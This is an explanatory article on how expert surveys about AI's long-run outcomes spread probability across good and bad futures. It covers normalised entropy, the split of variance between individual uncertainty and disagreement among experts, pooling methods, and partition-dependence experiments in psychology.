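# Flat expert credences about AI outcomes: what they mean and how to act on them

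## What have experts said about AI outcomes, and how flat are their answers?

Since the early 2010s, researchers have surveyed specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) about the long-run effects of advanced AI on humanity. In many of these surveys, respondents divide 100% among several outcomes, from very good to catastrophic. Many experts give some probability to nearly every outcome, and the average answers are also spread across nearly the whole list. In the largest such survey, respondents on average gave 23% to an extremely good outcome, 9% to one as bad as human extinction, and the rest to milder outcomes in between.

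A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability from 0 to 100%. Credences that cover every outcome on a list and add up to 100% form a *distribution*. In a *flat* distribution, the credences are equal or nearly equal, so each of five outcomes would get about 20%. A distribution can be *wide*, meaning that it rules out none of the outcomes, without being flat. For example, an expert who answers 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% has a wide distribution but thinks the first outcome is ten times as likely as the last.

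Flat answers are hard to interpret because they can arise in different ways. Suppose an expert assigns 20% to each of five outcomes. This may be a considered estimate, reached by weighing the arguments and finding that they balance. It may instead reflect ignorance, if the expert had no view and divided 100% evenly among the options. It may also reflect ambiguity, if the evidence does not single out one probability distribution. Such an expert might think any figure from 5% to 40% defensible for catastrophe, and write 20% only because the form requires a single number. Finally, the flatness may be an artifact of the question, its format or the averaging of many answers, with no flat belief behind it. The difference matters because a considered estimate can be used directly in a cost-benefit calculation, while an artifact should not be used at all. Testing these readings first requires knowing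 what the experts were asked, what they answered, and how even their answers are.

### The survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023. The team wrote to people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research, offered them $50 to take part, and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses.

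The question about outcomes concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as the stage at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then asked, "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be ..." Respondents were to give a probability for each kind of impact listed, with the probabilities adding to 100%.

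The survey question had five answer lines. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for 2,704 respondents, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results of the previous round, which used the same question.

| Outcome | Median 2022 | Mean 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 24% | 10% | 23% |
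| On balance good | 20% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

The medians do not add up to 100% (those for 2023 add up to 75%) because each is the middle answer for one outcome taken separately. Together, they may not match any single respondent's answers. The mean for "extremely good" is more than twice the median, so a minority of very hopeful answers raises the average. Averaging can also produce a flatter distribution than the individual answers.

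Grace and colleagues found that 64% of individual respondents gave a non-zero probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, though 1% on each was enough to count. For the extremely bad outcome, 38% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 58% gave at least 5%. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones, nearly half still gave 5% or more to the extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes likelier, 59% gave 5% or more to the extremely good one. AI Impacts concluded that there are "few confident optimists or pessimists" among the respondents. This seems right, but it doesn't show that individuals hold flat distributions, since a credence of 10% in the worst outcome is half the 20% that an even spread over the five outcomes would give it.

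To check how well their respondents represent the field, Grace and colleagues compared random samples of people who answered and people who did not. Industry researchers and women were under-represented, but they found nothing that would move the results far. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in industry, in academia and in every region they compared. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which lends some support to the ignorance reading. The paper's evidence conflicts on whether people who had thought harder gave different answers. In one breakdown, those who had thought more and those who had thought less share the same median of 5% for the worst outcome. In another, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave that outcome more than 10%, against 34% of those who had thought little. A group in which 71% answer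 above 10% cannot have a median of 5%, so either the two breakdowns divide the respondents differently or one of them contains an error.

Experts' answers had much the same general shape before the current wave of AI. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reported a 2012–13 survey with nearly the same five options. Respondents on average gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good" and 13% to "on balance bad", which leaves 35% for the neutral outcome and existential catastrophe together. In the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% each time, even though the date by which the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047 between the last two surveys. The unchanged median could reflect a considered estimate, if timing has little to do with how things turn out, or a habitual answer to a question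 that nobody knows how to approach.

### What surveys have found since

The major surveys of 2025 and 2026 did not use these five outcomes, so they do not give a direct update. The closest in form is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in AI risk about 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

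For each risk in their own field, the experts split 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The levels had reference points in ten areas of harm. For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" more than a million. For financial loss, "catastrophic" began at $100 billion. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, without further AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

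Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 remained at 5% or more.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". (A forecaster is calibrated if, of all the events to which they give 10%, about one in ten happens.) The 10% line is only a reference level, and small changes in the wording of the anchors could push a risk across it. The 24 probabilities can't be added up, because the risks overlap and their catastrophes would probably happen together. The panel members also specialise in AI risk, and some put themselves forward. People who choose to work on a danger may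 well think it larger than their colleagues do. Members rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

The 21.5% from the Delphi study and the 9% from the researcher survey are for different outcomes, so the higher figure doesn't show that experts have become more alarmed. A loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic in the Delphi study, whereas the survey gave human extinction as an example of its worst outcome.

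The Delphi panel's distributions for the two highest risks are wide but not flat. The catastrophic level received almost exactly 20%, the share it would get in an even spread. But the mean severity for both risks was 3.49, while an even spread over levels numbered 1 to 5 has a mean of 3. The distributions therefore lean towards serious harm, with much of their weight on the substantial and severe levels.

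In a third study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists for the probability of each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years' worth of research in months or days. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Respondents judged which scenario would fit best overall, even if progress turned out to be uneven.

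The survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. According to the study's summary, 69 economists gave on average 47% to the moderate scenario for AI progress and 14% to the rapid one, which leaves 39% for the slow one. Their combined 61% for the moderate and rapid scenarios was close to the 62% from 52 experts in AI industry and policy, the 59% from the general public, and the 55% from 38 superforecasters, people selected for an exceptional record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The scenarios describe the speed of progress, so these forecasts don't directly show whether the economists expect AI to go well.

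The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked narrower questions about good and bad outcomes, and experts again gave some probability to both extremes. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance, if AI progress is rapid, that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance, also assuming rapid progress, that two of today's eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040. These probabilities are for separate events, so they can't be called flat or uneven, but they are consistent with experts not ruling out either extreme.

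### A measure of flatness

To compare distributions with different numbers of outcomes, it helps to have a single number. The usual choice is entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, divided by the largest value it could take. For K outcomes with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the normalised entropy is

E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K

where ln is the natural logarithm and an outcome with probability zero contributes nothing. E is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and 1 when every outcome has the same share.

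For the economists, the moderate scenario contributes 0.47 × 0.755 = 0.355, the slow one 0.39 × 0.942 = 0.367, and the rapid one 0.14 × 1.966 = 0.275. These sum to 0.997, and dividing by ln 3 (1.099) gives E ≈ 0.91.

The economists thought the moderate scenario more than three times as likely as the rapid one, even though that score looks close to perfectly even. This is possible because, near an even split, E's shortfall from 1 grows roughly with the *square* of each probability's distance from its even share. The rapid scenario is 19 percentage points below its even share of 33%, which is a large gap to anyone planning for it, but 0.19 squared is less than 0.04. E falls steeply only once one outcome dominates; a split of 80%, 10% and 10%, for example, scores 0.58. E also doesn't depend on which outcome has which probability. If the researchers' 23% for "extremely good" and 9% for "extremely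 bad" were swapped, E would be exactly the same, though hardly anyone would regard the two results as equivalent. It is therefore safer to report E together with the ratio of the largest probability to the smallest.

| Mean credences | Distribution (%) | E | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 (extremely good to extremely bad) | 24, 26, 18, 17, 14 | 0.98 | 1.9 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (same order) | 23, 29, 21, 18, 9 | 0.96 | 3.2 |
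| Economists, 2025–26 (slow, moderate, rapid) | 39, 47, 14 | 0.91 | 3.4 |

Any cutoff for "nearly even" is a convention. If the most likely outcome can have up to twice the probability of the least likely, only the researchers' 2022 means qualify as flat. Their 2023 means are nearly even across four outcomes but clearly lower for the fifth, the extremely bad one. The economists gave nearly equal probabilities to slow and moderate progress and much less to rapid progress. Taken as a whole, both distributions are wide but not flat. The same is true of the researchers' medians, which ranged from 5% to 25% in 2023.

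### Credences and polls

In many surveys each respondent picks one option, and the result is a percentage of people that looks just like a probability in print. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, polled 350 foreign policy experts this way about the world of 2035. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026), Brandt and Segal report that 46% expected the ability to develop frontier AI to stay with a few actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. The normalised entropy of that split is above 0.99, so it is flatter than anything in the table, but it would be just as flat if all 350 respondents were certain of their answer. Brandt and Segal think the split reflects two incompatible views, that frontier AI will stay expensive because progress depends on ever more data and computing power, and that technical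 breakthroughs will make it cheap.

The same caution applies to the best-known figure from the researcher survey, that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The 38% is the share of respondents whose credence was 10% or higher, not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

Some questions fall between the two kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same experts repeatedly, and it asked them to predict how the panel would vote at the end of 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the result: the average expert thought that 23% of panelists would say that the world most resembled a rapid scenario, and 28% a slow one. The 23% is a predicted share of votes, which can differ from the probability of rapid progress. For example, an expert could be sure that progress will be moderate and equally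 sure that colleagues will disagree about what to call it. That expert would confidently predict a divided vote, but the answer would look like uncertainty about AI.

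## Does each expert hold a flat view, or only the average?

An average of many experts' answers can be flat because each expert is uncertain, or because the experts are confident of different outcomes and their answers balance out. Most published results on AI outcomes are averages or medians, so it takes some work to find out which explanation is right.

### Two panels with the same average

Suppose the experts on two panels each divide 100% among five outcomes, numbered from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). On the first panel, every expert gives 20% to each outcome. The second panel has five equally large camps, and each camp gives 80% to a different outcome and 5% to each of the other four. The second panel's average for each outcome is (80 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 20%, the same as the first panel's.

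A regulator will get the same answer from any member of the first panel, but on the second panel, the confident forecast they hear will depend on which member they consult. Whichever outcome occurs, four-fifths of the second panel will have given it a probability of only 5%.

A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, separates the two cases. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for a panel whose members count equally it splits into two parts:

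total variance = mean of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The first part measures within-expert uncertainty, or how widely one expert spreads probability over the outcomes. The second measures between-expert disagreement, or how far apart the experts' means are. In the first panel, every expert has a mean of 3 and a variance of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2. Within-expert uncertainty is therefore 2, and between-expert disagreement is 0 because the means are all the same. The calculation for the second panel follows.

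| Camp gives 80% to | Its mean | Its variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Outcome 2 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Outcome 3 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Outcome 4 | 3.75 | 0.69 |
| Outcome 5 | 4.50 | 1.25 |

The experts' variances average 0.875, and the variance of their five means is 1.125. The total is again 2, but more than half of it now comes from disagreement between the experts.

Within-expert uncertainty still makes up 44% of the total in a panel where everyone is 80% sure, because variance squares distances. The 5% that the most hopeful camp puts on the worst outcome therefore adds a lot to the total. So a within-expert share of nearly half is no evidence that the individual experts' views are close to flat.

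The split also depends on treating the outcomes as equally spaced numbers, and it can miss disagreement. Suppose half of a panel is certain of outcome 3, and the other half gives 50% to outcome 1 and 50% to outcome 5. The two halves give probability to entirely different outcomes, yet both have a mean of 3, so the formula counts all of the variance as uncertainty. Normalised entropy avoids this problem because it ignores the order of the outcomes. In the panel of five camps, the average distribution scores 1, the maximum, while each expert's own distribution scores 0.48.

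### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, measures the two parts most directly for forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on its first three surveys. The 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, chosen as the kind of people policymakers would consult. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions and took the median expert 44 minutes.

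Participants differed somewhat from the people the team invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for such differences, and the overall results barely changed.

On the questions that let experts express their uncertainty, 49% of the total variation comes from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. On some questions, experts disagree widely. A quarter of them expect drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expect them to bring in less than 10%.

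To get the split, the team asked each expert for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their forecast for each quantity. A 25th percentile of 9%, for example, means the expert sees a one-in-four chance of a figure below 9%. The team then fitted a curve to the three numbers to represent the expert's whole distribution. They used a beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with a limit on one side only, such as investment. They averaged the curves into one pooled distribution, using the survey weights, and applied the law of total variance to it.

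The fitted curves are the weak point. An expert who gives the 25th and 75th percentiles has described only the middle half of the distribution, and the choice of curve determines the rest. Variance depends heavily on those outer regions, where Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be less reliable.

For this reason they also report figures that don't depend on the curves. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%, and the middle half of the experts' best guesses ran from 9% to 30%. The experts also gave their own 25th and 75th percentiles, which had medians of 9% and 28%. A typical expert's range was about as wide as the range across experts, which is consistent with the curves' split for this question of 53% within experts and 47% between them. These figures are better evidence of individual uncertainty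 than the percentage split, because they show directly that experts allowed for outcomes differing by a factor of three.

For the same question about work hours, each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts both grew with the time horizon, but disagreement grew faster. The within-expert share fell from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030, while the standard deviation of the pooled distribution (the square root of its variance) rose from 5.7 to 22 percentage points.

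The 49/51 split covers quantities such as work hours, investment and benchmark scores, not whether advanced AI will be good or bad for humanity. Experts could be more or less divided on that question.

### What economists disagree about

In its study of economists, the Forecasting Research Institute separated uncertainty from disagreement and also examined where the disagreement comes from. Two economists may forecast different growth rates because they expect AI to progress at different speeds, or because they expect different effects from the same progress.

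The respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for outcomes such as growth in gross domestic product (GDP), first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid AI progress. They also gave the probability of rapid progress. From these answers the team worked out what each respondent must expect if progress is slow or moderate, treating those two scenarios as one. In 11% to 21% of cases, depending on the question, an economist's answers implied a negative variance for the combined scenario. This is impossible, so the team left those cases out.

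Total variance then has four parts. Two come from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur and about the outcome within a scenario. The other two come from disagreement among forecasters about how likely the scenarios are ("pace" in the table) and about the outcome within a scenario ("effects").

| Forecast | Uncertainty: effects | Disagreement: effects | Uncertainty: pace | Disagreement: pace |
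|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, GDP growth 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists, GDP growth 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Economists, labour force participation 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Economists, wealth inequality 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| AI experts, labour force participation 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

In every row, disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy far exceeds disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects. Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite when he compared published growth forecasts in 2025.

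The economists do disagree about pace. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement hardly shows in the table because they expect the scenarios to have similar effects on growth. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% a year with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. The pace component equals the squared gap between average expected growth with and without rapid progress, multiplied by the variance of the probabilities that forecasters give to rapid progress. Because the gap is so small, the component would have been at most about 5%, the sum of the two pace columns for 2030, even if every economist had been certain either that progress would be rapid or that it would not, with the same average probability and the same gap.

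The study includes an invented example that has the opposite result. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%. Here disagreement about pace makes up 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects only 3%, because the scenarios lead to very different economies. So the method can detect disagreement about pace when it matters for the forecast, but the study found that it matters very little for these economists and these outcomes.

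Combining the slow and moderate scenarios may also hide some disagreement about pace, because differences between economists who expect slow progress and those who expect moderate progress are counted as disagreement within the combined scenario. For growth in 2030, this effect must be small. Even if half of the economists were certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, the gap between 2.0% and 2.6% growth would produce only about 4% of the total variance, compared with the 16.1% in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute is also concerned that respondents may have pictured different levels of AI under the same label. It thinks this had a limited effect, because respondents whose written reasons departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

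The table also shows that the balance between uncertainty and disagreement depends on the question. Uncertainty accounts for about 84% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, but only 38% in the AI experts' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050. A likely reason is that growth has a long and fairly stable record, which the survey displayed, so everyone had the same starting point. There is no comparable record for an economy with AI that outperforms people at most work. If this explanation is right, forecasts of whether AI will go well may also contain more disagreement than growth forecasts, because they have no past record to start from either.

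### The answers of individual AI researchers

The best evidence on the question about good and bad outcomes is a set of charts that show each respondent's answer as a separate bar, divided into five colours. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) has charts for the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues show 800 randomly chosen answers from 2023. Some respondents put nearly all their probability on good outcomes, some put nearly all of it on bad ones, and many gave mixed answers in between.

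The charts don't show how many experts gave flat answers, but the published percentages set an upper limit on that number. An individual answer is nearly flat if, as with the averages, its largest probability is at most twice its smallest. If the smallest of the five probabilities is m, the other four are at most 2m each, so all five add up to at most 9m. They must add up to 100%, so m is at least 11%. A nearly flat answer therefore assigns at least 11% to every outcome, including the extremely bad one.

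In 2023, only 38% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome 10% or more, so at most 38% can have given nearly flat answers. The true figure is probably a good deal lower, because 10% is a round number that respondents are likely to choose, and it is too low to count as nearly flat. At most about 28% can have given an exactly flat answer, with 20% on each outcome, because one respondent in ten gave the extremely bad outcome 25% or more, which is too high. The 36% of respondents who gave zero to at least one of the two extreme outcomes did not even have wide distributions.

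The difference between individual and average views is clearest in the 2022 survey. Its mean answer was flat by the same two-to-one test, but only 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 10% or more, so at least 52% did not hold nearly flat views.

A small group contributed a large part of the average credence in catastrophe. According to AI Impacts, the share of respondents who gave the extremely bad outcome at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Those 9% must have supplied at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points in the 2022 mean. Some researchers were confident in the other direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 11% of respondents to a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers put all their probability on the two good outcomes and none on the neutral or bad ones, and suggests that this may be a sign of overconfidence.

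Many AI researchers are individually uncertain, but only a minority hold a flat view, and confident optimists and pessimists do much to flatten the average. The researchers therefore resemble neither of the two imaginary panels. Calculating an exact split like LEAP's would require the individual answers behind the charts, not just the published averages.

### How pooling changes the shape

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* defines a pooling method as a rule that takes several experts' distributions, with a weight for each expert, and returns a single distribution. The simplest is the *linear pool*, the average of the experts' probabilities. For outcome k and experts 1 to n with weights w₁ to w_n that add up to 1, it is

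P(k) = w₁p₁(k) + w₂p₂(k) + … + w_n p_n(k)

Most surveys give everyone the same weight, which raises the separate question of whether some experts deserve more.

A linear pool tends to be flatter than the experts' individual distributions. Its entropy is never lower than the average entropy of those distributions, and the two are equal only if all the experts agree.

Medians and geometric pools treat disagreement differently. A *geometric pool* is the nth root of the product of n experts' probabilities for each outcome, rescaled so that the results add up to 100%. Suppose four experts give catastrophe a 1% chance and a fifth gives it 60%.

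| Method | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Mean (linear pool) | 12.8% |
| Geometric pool | 2.7% |
| Median | 1.0% |

The mean is nearly thirteen times the median, and one person accounts for almost all of the difference. The median would stay at 1% even if the fifth expert were certain of catastrophe. The geometric pool falls between the two because it works with ratios, and the four experts who put the odds at 99 to 1 against pull it strongly toward 1%. None of the three methods is neutral, and a newspaper could accurately report any of the three results as "what experts think".

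With more than two outcomes, medians can also add up to much less than 100%, as they did in the researcher survey. In the panel of five camps, four of the five give any given outcome 5%, so the median for every outcome is 5%, the medians total 25%, and none of the confident 80% answers shows up in them. Murphy and colleagues report medians for most questions but use means for questions about AI scenarios to keep the total at 100%.

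Geometric pooling can't recover the confidence of the five camps either, since every outcome gets one answer of 80% and four of 5%, and the result is again 20% each. If even one expert gives an outcome 0%, its pooled probability is also 0%, whatever the others answered. In the 2019 survey, the 11% who ruled out everything except good outcomes would have reduced the other three outcomes to 0%. Anyone applying the method to surveys like these must first replace the zeros with small positive numbers, and the result will depend on which numbers they choose.

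Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a linear pool, or average, of two or more different forecasts is always miscalibrated if each forecast is well calibrated by itself. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are too close to the middle.

The average of calibrated forecasts can be underconfident. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each watch a different sign that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each forecasts 80% when their sign is positive and 20% when it is negative, so both are calibrated. When both signs are positive, the average forecast is 80%. But both signs are positive in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the cases in which the event happens, and in only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the cases in which it doesn't. So when both signs are positive, the event happens 64 times out of 68, or 94% of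 the time. The 80% average is too low because two independent signs are stronger evidence than one, and averaging doesn't account for that.

The averages from AI surveys should not simply be made more extreme. The theorem assumes calibrated forecasters, and Grace and colleagues see signs that their respondents are not accurate. One sign is that the answers vary so widely that few can be close to the truth. If individuals are overconfident, averaging may partly correct their error by flattening the result. AI researchers also read many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two forecasters with independent information.

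Statisticians have methods for correcting a linear pool. Ranjan and Gneiting pass the average through an adjustable curve that can push it away from the middle, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extends the analysis to forecasts of continuous quantities. The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* describes another method, which takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds and makes the result more extreme by an adjustable factor. This method did better than the mean and the median on a set of real forecasts, and the best factor was somewhere between about 1.2 and 3.9.

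All these corrections have to be fitted to past forecasts whose outcomes are known. No such outcomes exist yet for the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, so nobody can tell whether the averages should be sharpened, or by how much. LEAP and the economists' study use the linear pool to show the full spread of expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a pool built for accuracy would hide the disagreement the institute wanted to measure.

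## Would the answers change if the outcomes were divided differently?

An expert's answer may depend on how the survey divides the possible futures as well as on what the expert believes. Grace and colleagues offered AI researchers five outcomes, but they could have offered two (extinction or no extinction) or ten. The way a question divides the possible futures is its *partition*. Psychologists call it *partition dependence* when people give the same event different probabilities under different partitions.

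The usual explanation is that people start by giving every listed outcome the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. With K outcomes the starting point is 1/K, known as the *ignorance prior*. Their answers end up too close to 20% for each item on a list of five, and too close to 50% for an event the survey asks about alone. Some of the flatness in the AI surveys could therefore come from the way the outcomes were listed.

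### Experiments with students and decision analysts

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, changed the partition by rewording a question. They asked some University of Chicago undergraduates for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The median answer was 30% for the first wording and 15%, close to 1/7, for the second, according to Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*.

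That question came from a study in which 94 people also answered questions about a lacrosse league and the stock market. Among those who saw the wording that suggests many possibilities, 49% of answers matched the ignorance prior for that wording, compared with 19% among those who saw the yes-or-no wording. The difference between the groups was about 0.55 standard deviations.

The many-possibilities wording might simply make people give lower numbers. To rule this out, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would be a weekday. Counting days gives a starting point of 5/7, or 71%, while counting yes and no gives 50%. The mean answer was higher with the many-possibilities wording, at 72%, than with the yes-or-no wording, at 61%. Another 73 people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant at a company that would hire 10 of its 100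 applicants. Even with this information, their median answer was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with the many-possibilities wording.

In the experiments most like the AI surveys, respondents divided probability over a printed list. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession includes getting probabilities from experts, to forecast how many members the society would have in five years. One group saw five ranges, with only the top one above 1,000 members, and gave a median probability of 12% to more than 1,000. The other group saw five ranges with four above 1,000, and the probabilities they gave those four added up to a median of 27%.

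Fox and Clemen also asked business students with training in probability where two stock indices would close at the end of the year. Half of the students saw "4,000 or below" as one of four ranges, and the other half saw it divided into three of the four ranges. On the NASDAQ, which the students knew fairly well, the median probability of a close at 4,000 or below rose from 25% to 50%. On the Jakarta index, for which the median student rated their own knowledge at 0 out of 10, it rose from 25% to 75%, which matches splitting the probability evenly across the four ranges.

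Vividness is a rival explanation, since a possibility with its own line is harder to overlook. Fox and Clemen tested this with a question about which business school would next top a ranking. Respondents did not give an option a higher probability when it named several schools, but they gave those schools a higher total when each had its own line. If the same holds for AI surveys, adding "e.g. human extinction" to an option should change the answers less than splitting the option in two.

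### The replication

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 American adults recruited online. They registered their plan in advance. Each person answered every question in one of the two wordings.

The effect was clear for the Sunday question (0.25 standard deviations), the weekday question (0.48) and the job question (0.40). It was smaller for the lacrosse question (0.15), where only one of two statistical tests detected it, and for the stock question (0.08) it was too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest failure to replicate was in participants' actual choices. In 2003, 23% of participants took a bet on a stock when the wording suggested yes or no, compared with 11% when it suggested 30 possible winners. In the replication, the shares were 21% and 24%.

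Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, but conclude that partition dependence is more "context-dependent than expected". *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records the result as "mixed". The effects may have been weaker partly because rewording a question is a poor way to control how people divide up the possibilities. Of those who saw the yes-or-no version of the Sunday question, 34% still answered within five percentage points of 1/7, and only 19% within five points of 50%.

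An AI survey shows respondents a list of outcomes and requires their answers to add up to 100%, so they can hardly ignore how the outcomes are divided. Fox and Clemen's experiments are therefore the better guide, but the replication did not cover them. Feldman's team had earlier repeated experiments in which people spread choices or resources over groups of options, and most of the effects were very large.

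### A formula for the pull towards an even split

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model such answers as a mixture of an even split and the person's own evidence:

stated probability = λ/K + (1 − λ)s

K is the number of outcomes on the list, s is the support that the person's evidence gives to the outcome, and λ (lambda) is the weight on the even split. The answer depends only on the evidence when λ is 0 and only on the list when λ is 1.

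Suppose an expert's evidence supports a 2% chance of catastrophe and λ is 0.5. If the question has only two outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe, the expert answers 25% + 1% = 26%. With five outcomes the answer is 11%, and with ten it is 6%.

Neither λ nor s can be read off a single answer, because a stated 11% could also come from s = 11% and λ = 0. Asking under two partitions solves this. If s and λ stay the same, the answers differ only because the starting points differ, so

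λ = (difference between the answers) / (difference between the starting points)

For the decision analysts, "more than 1,000 members" filled one of the five lines in one version and four in the other, so the starting points were 20% and 80%. Their answers were 12% and 27%, so λ = (27 − 12)/(80 − 20) = 0.25. The formula then gives s = (12 − 0.25 × 20)/0.75, or about 9%.

The same calculation works for the other experiments. The first three rows below use Fox and Clemen's medians, and the rest use Ding and Feldman's means.

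| Event | Starting points | Answers | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society has over 1,000 members | 20%, 80% | 12%, 27% | 0.25 |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25%, 75% | 25%, 50% | 0.50 |
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25%, 75% | 25%, 75% | 1.00 |
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50%, 14% | 32%, 27% | 0.15 |
| Named team wins lacrosse title | 50%, 14% | 28%, 25% | 0.08 |
| Named stock rises most | 50%, 3% | 20%, 18% | 0.04 |
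| Warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 57%, 67% | 0.47 |
| Applicant gets the job | 50%, 10% | 60%, 48% | 0.31 |

These figures are rough because they treat a whole group as one person, but λ is clearly not a fixed trait of a population. The same 603 people answered the Sunday and weekday questions about next week's weather, and λ was three times as large for one question as for the other, so nobody can use a value from this table to correct an AI survey.

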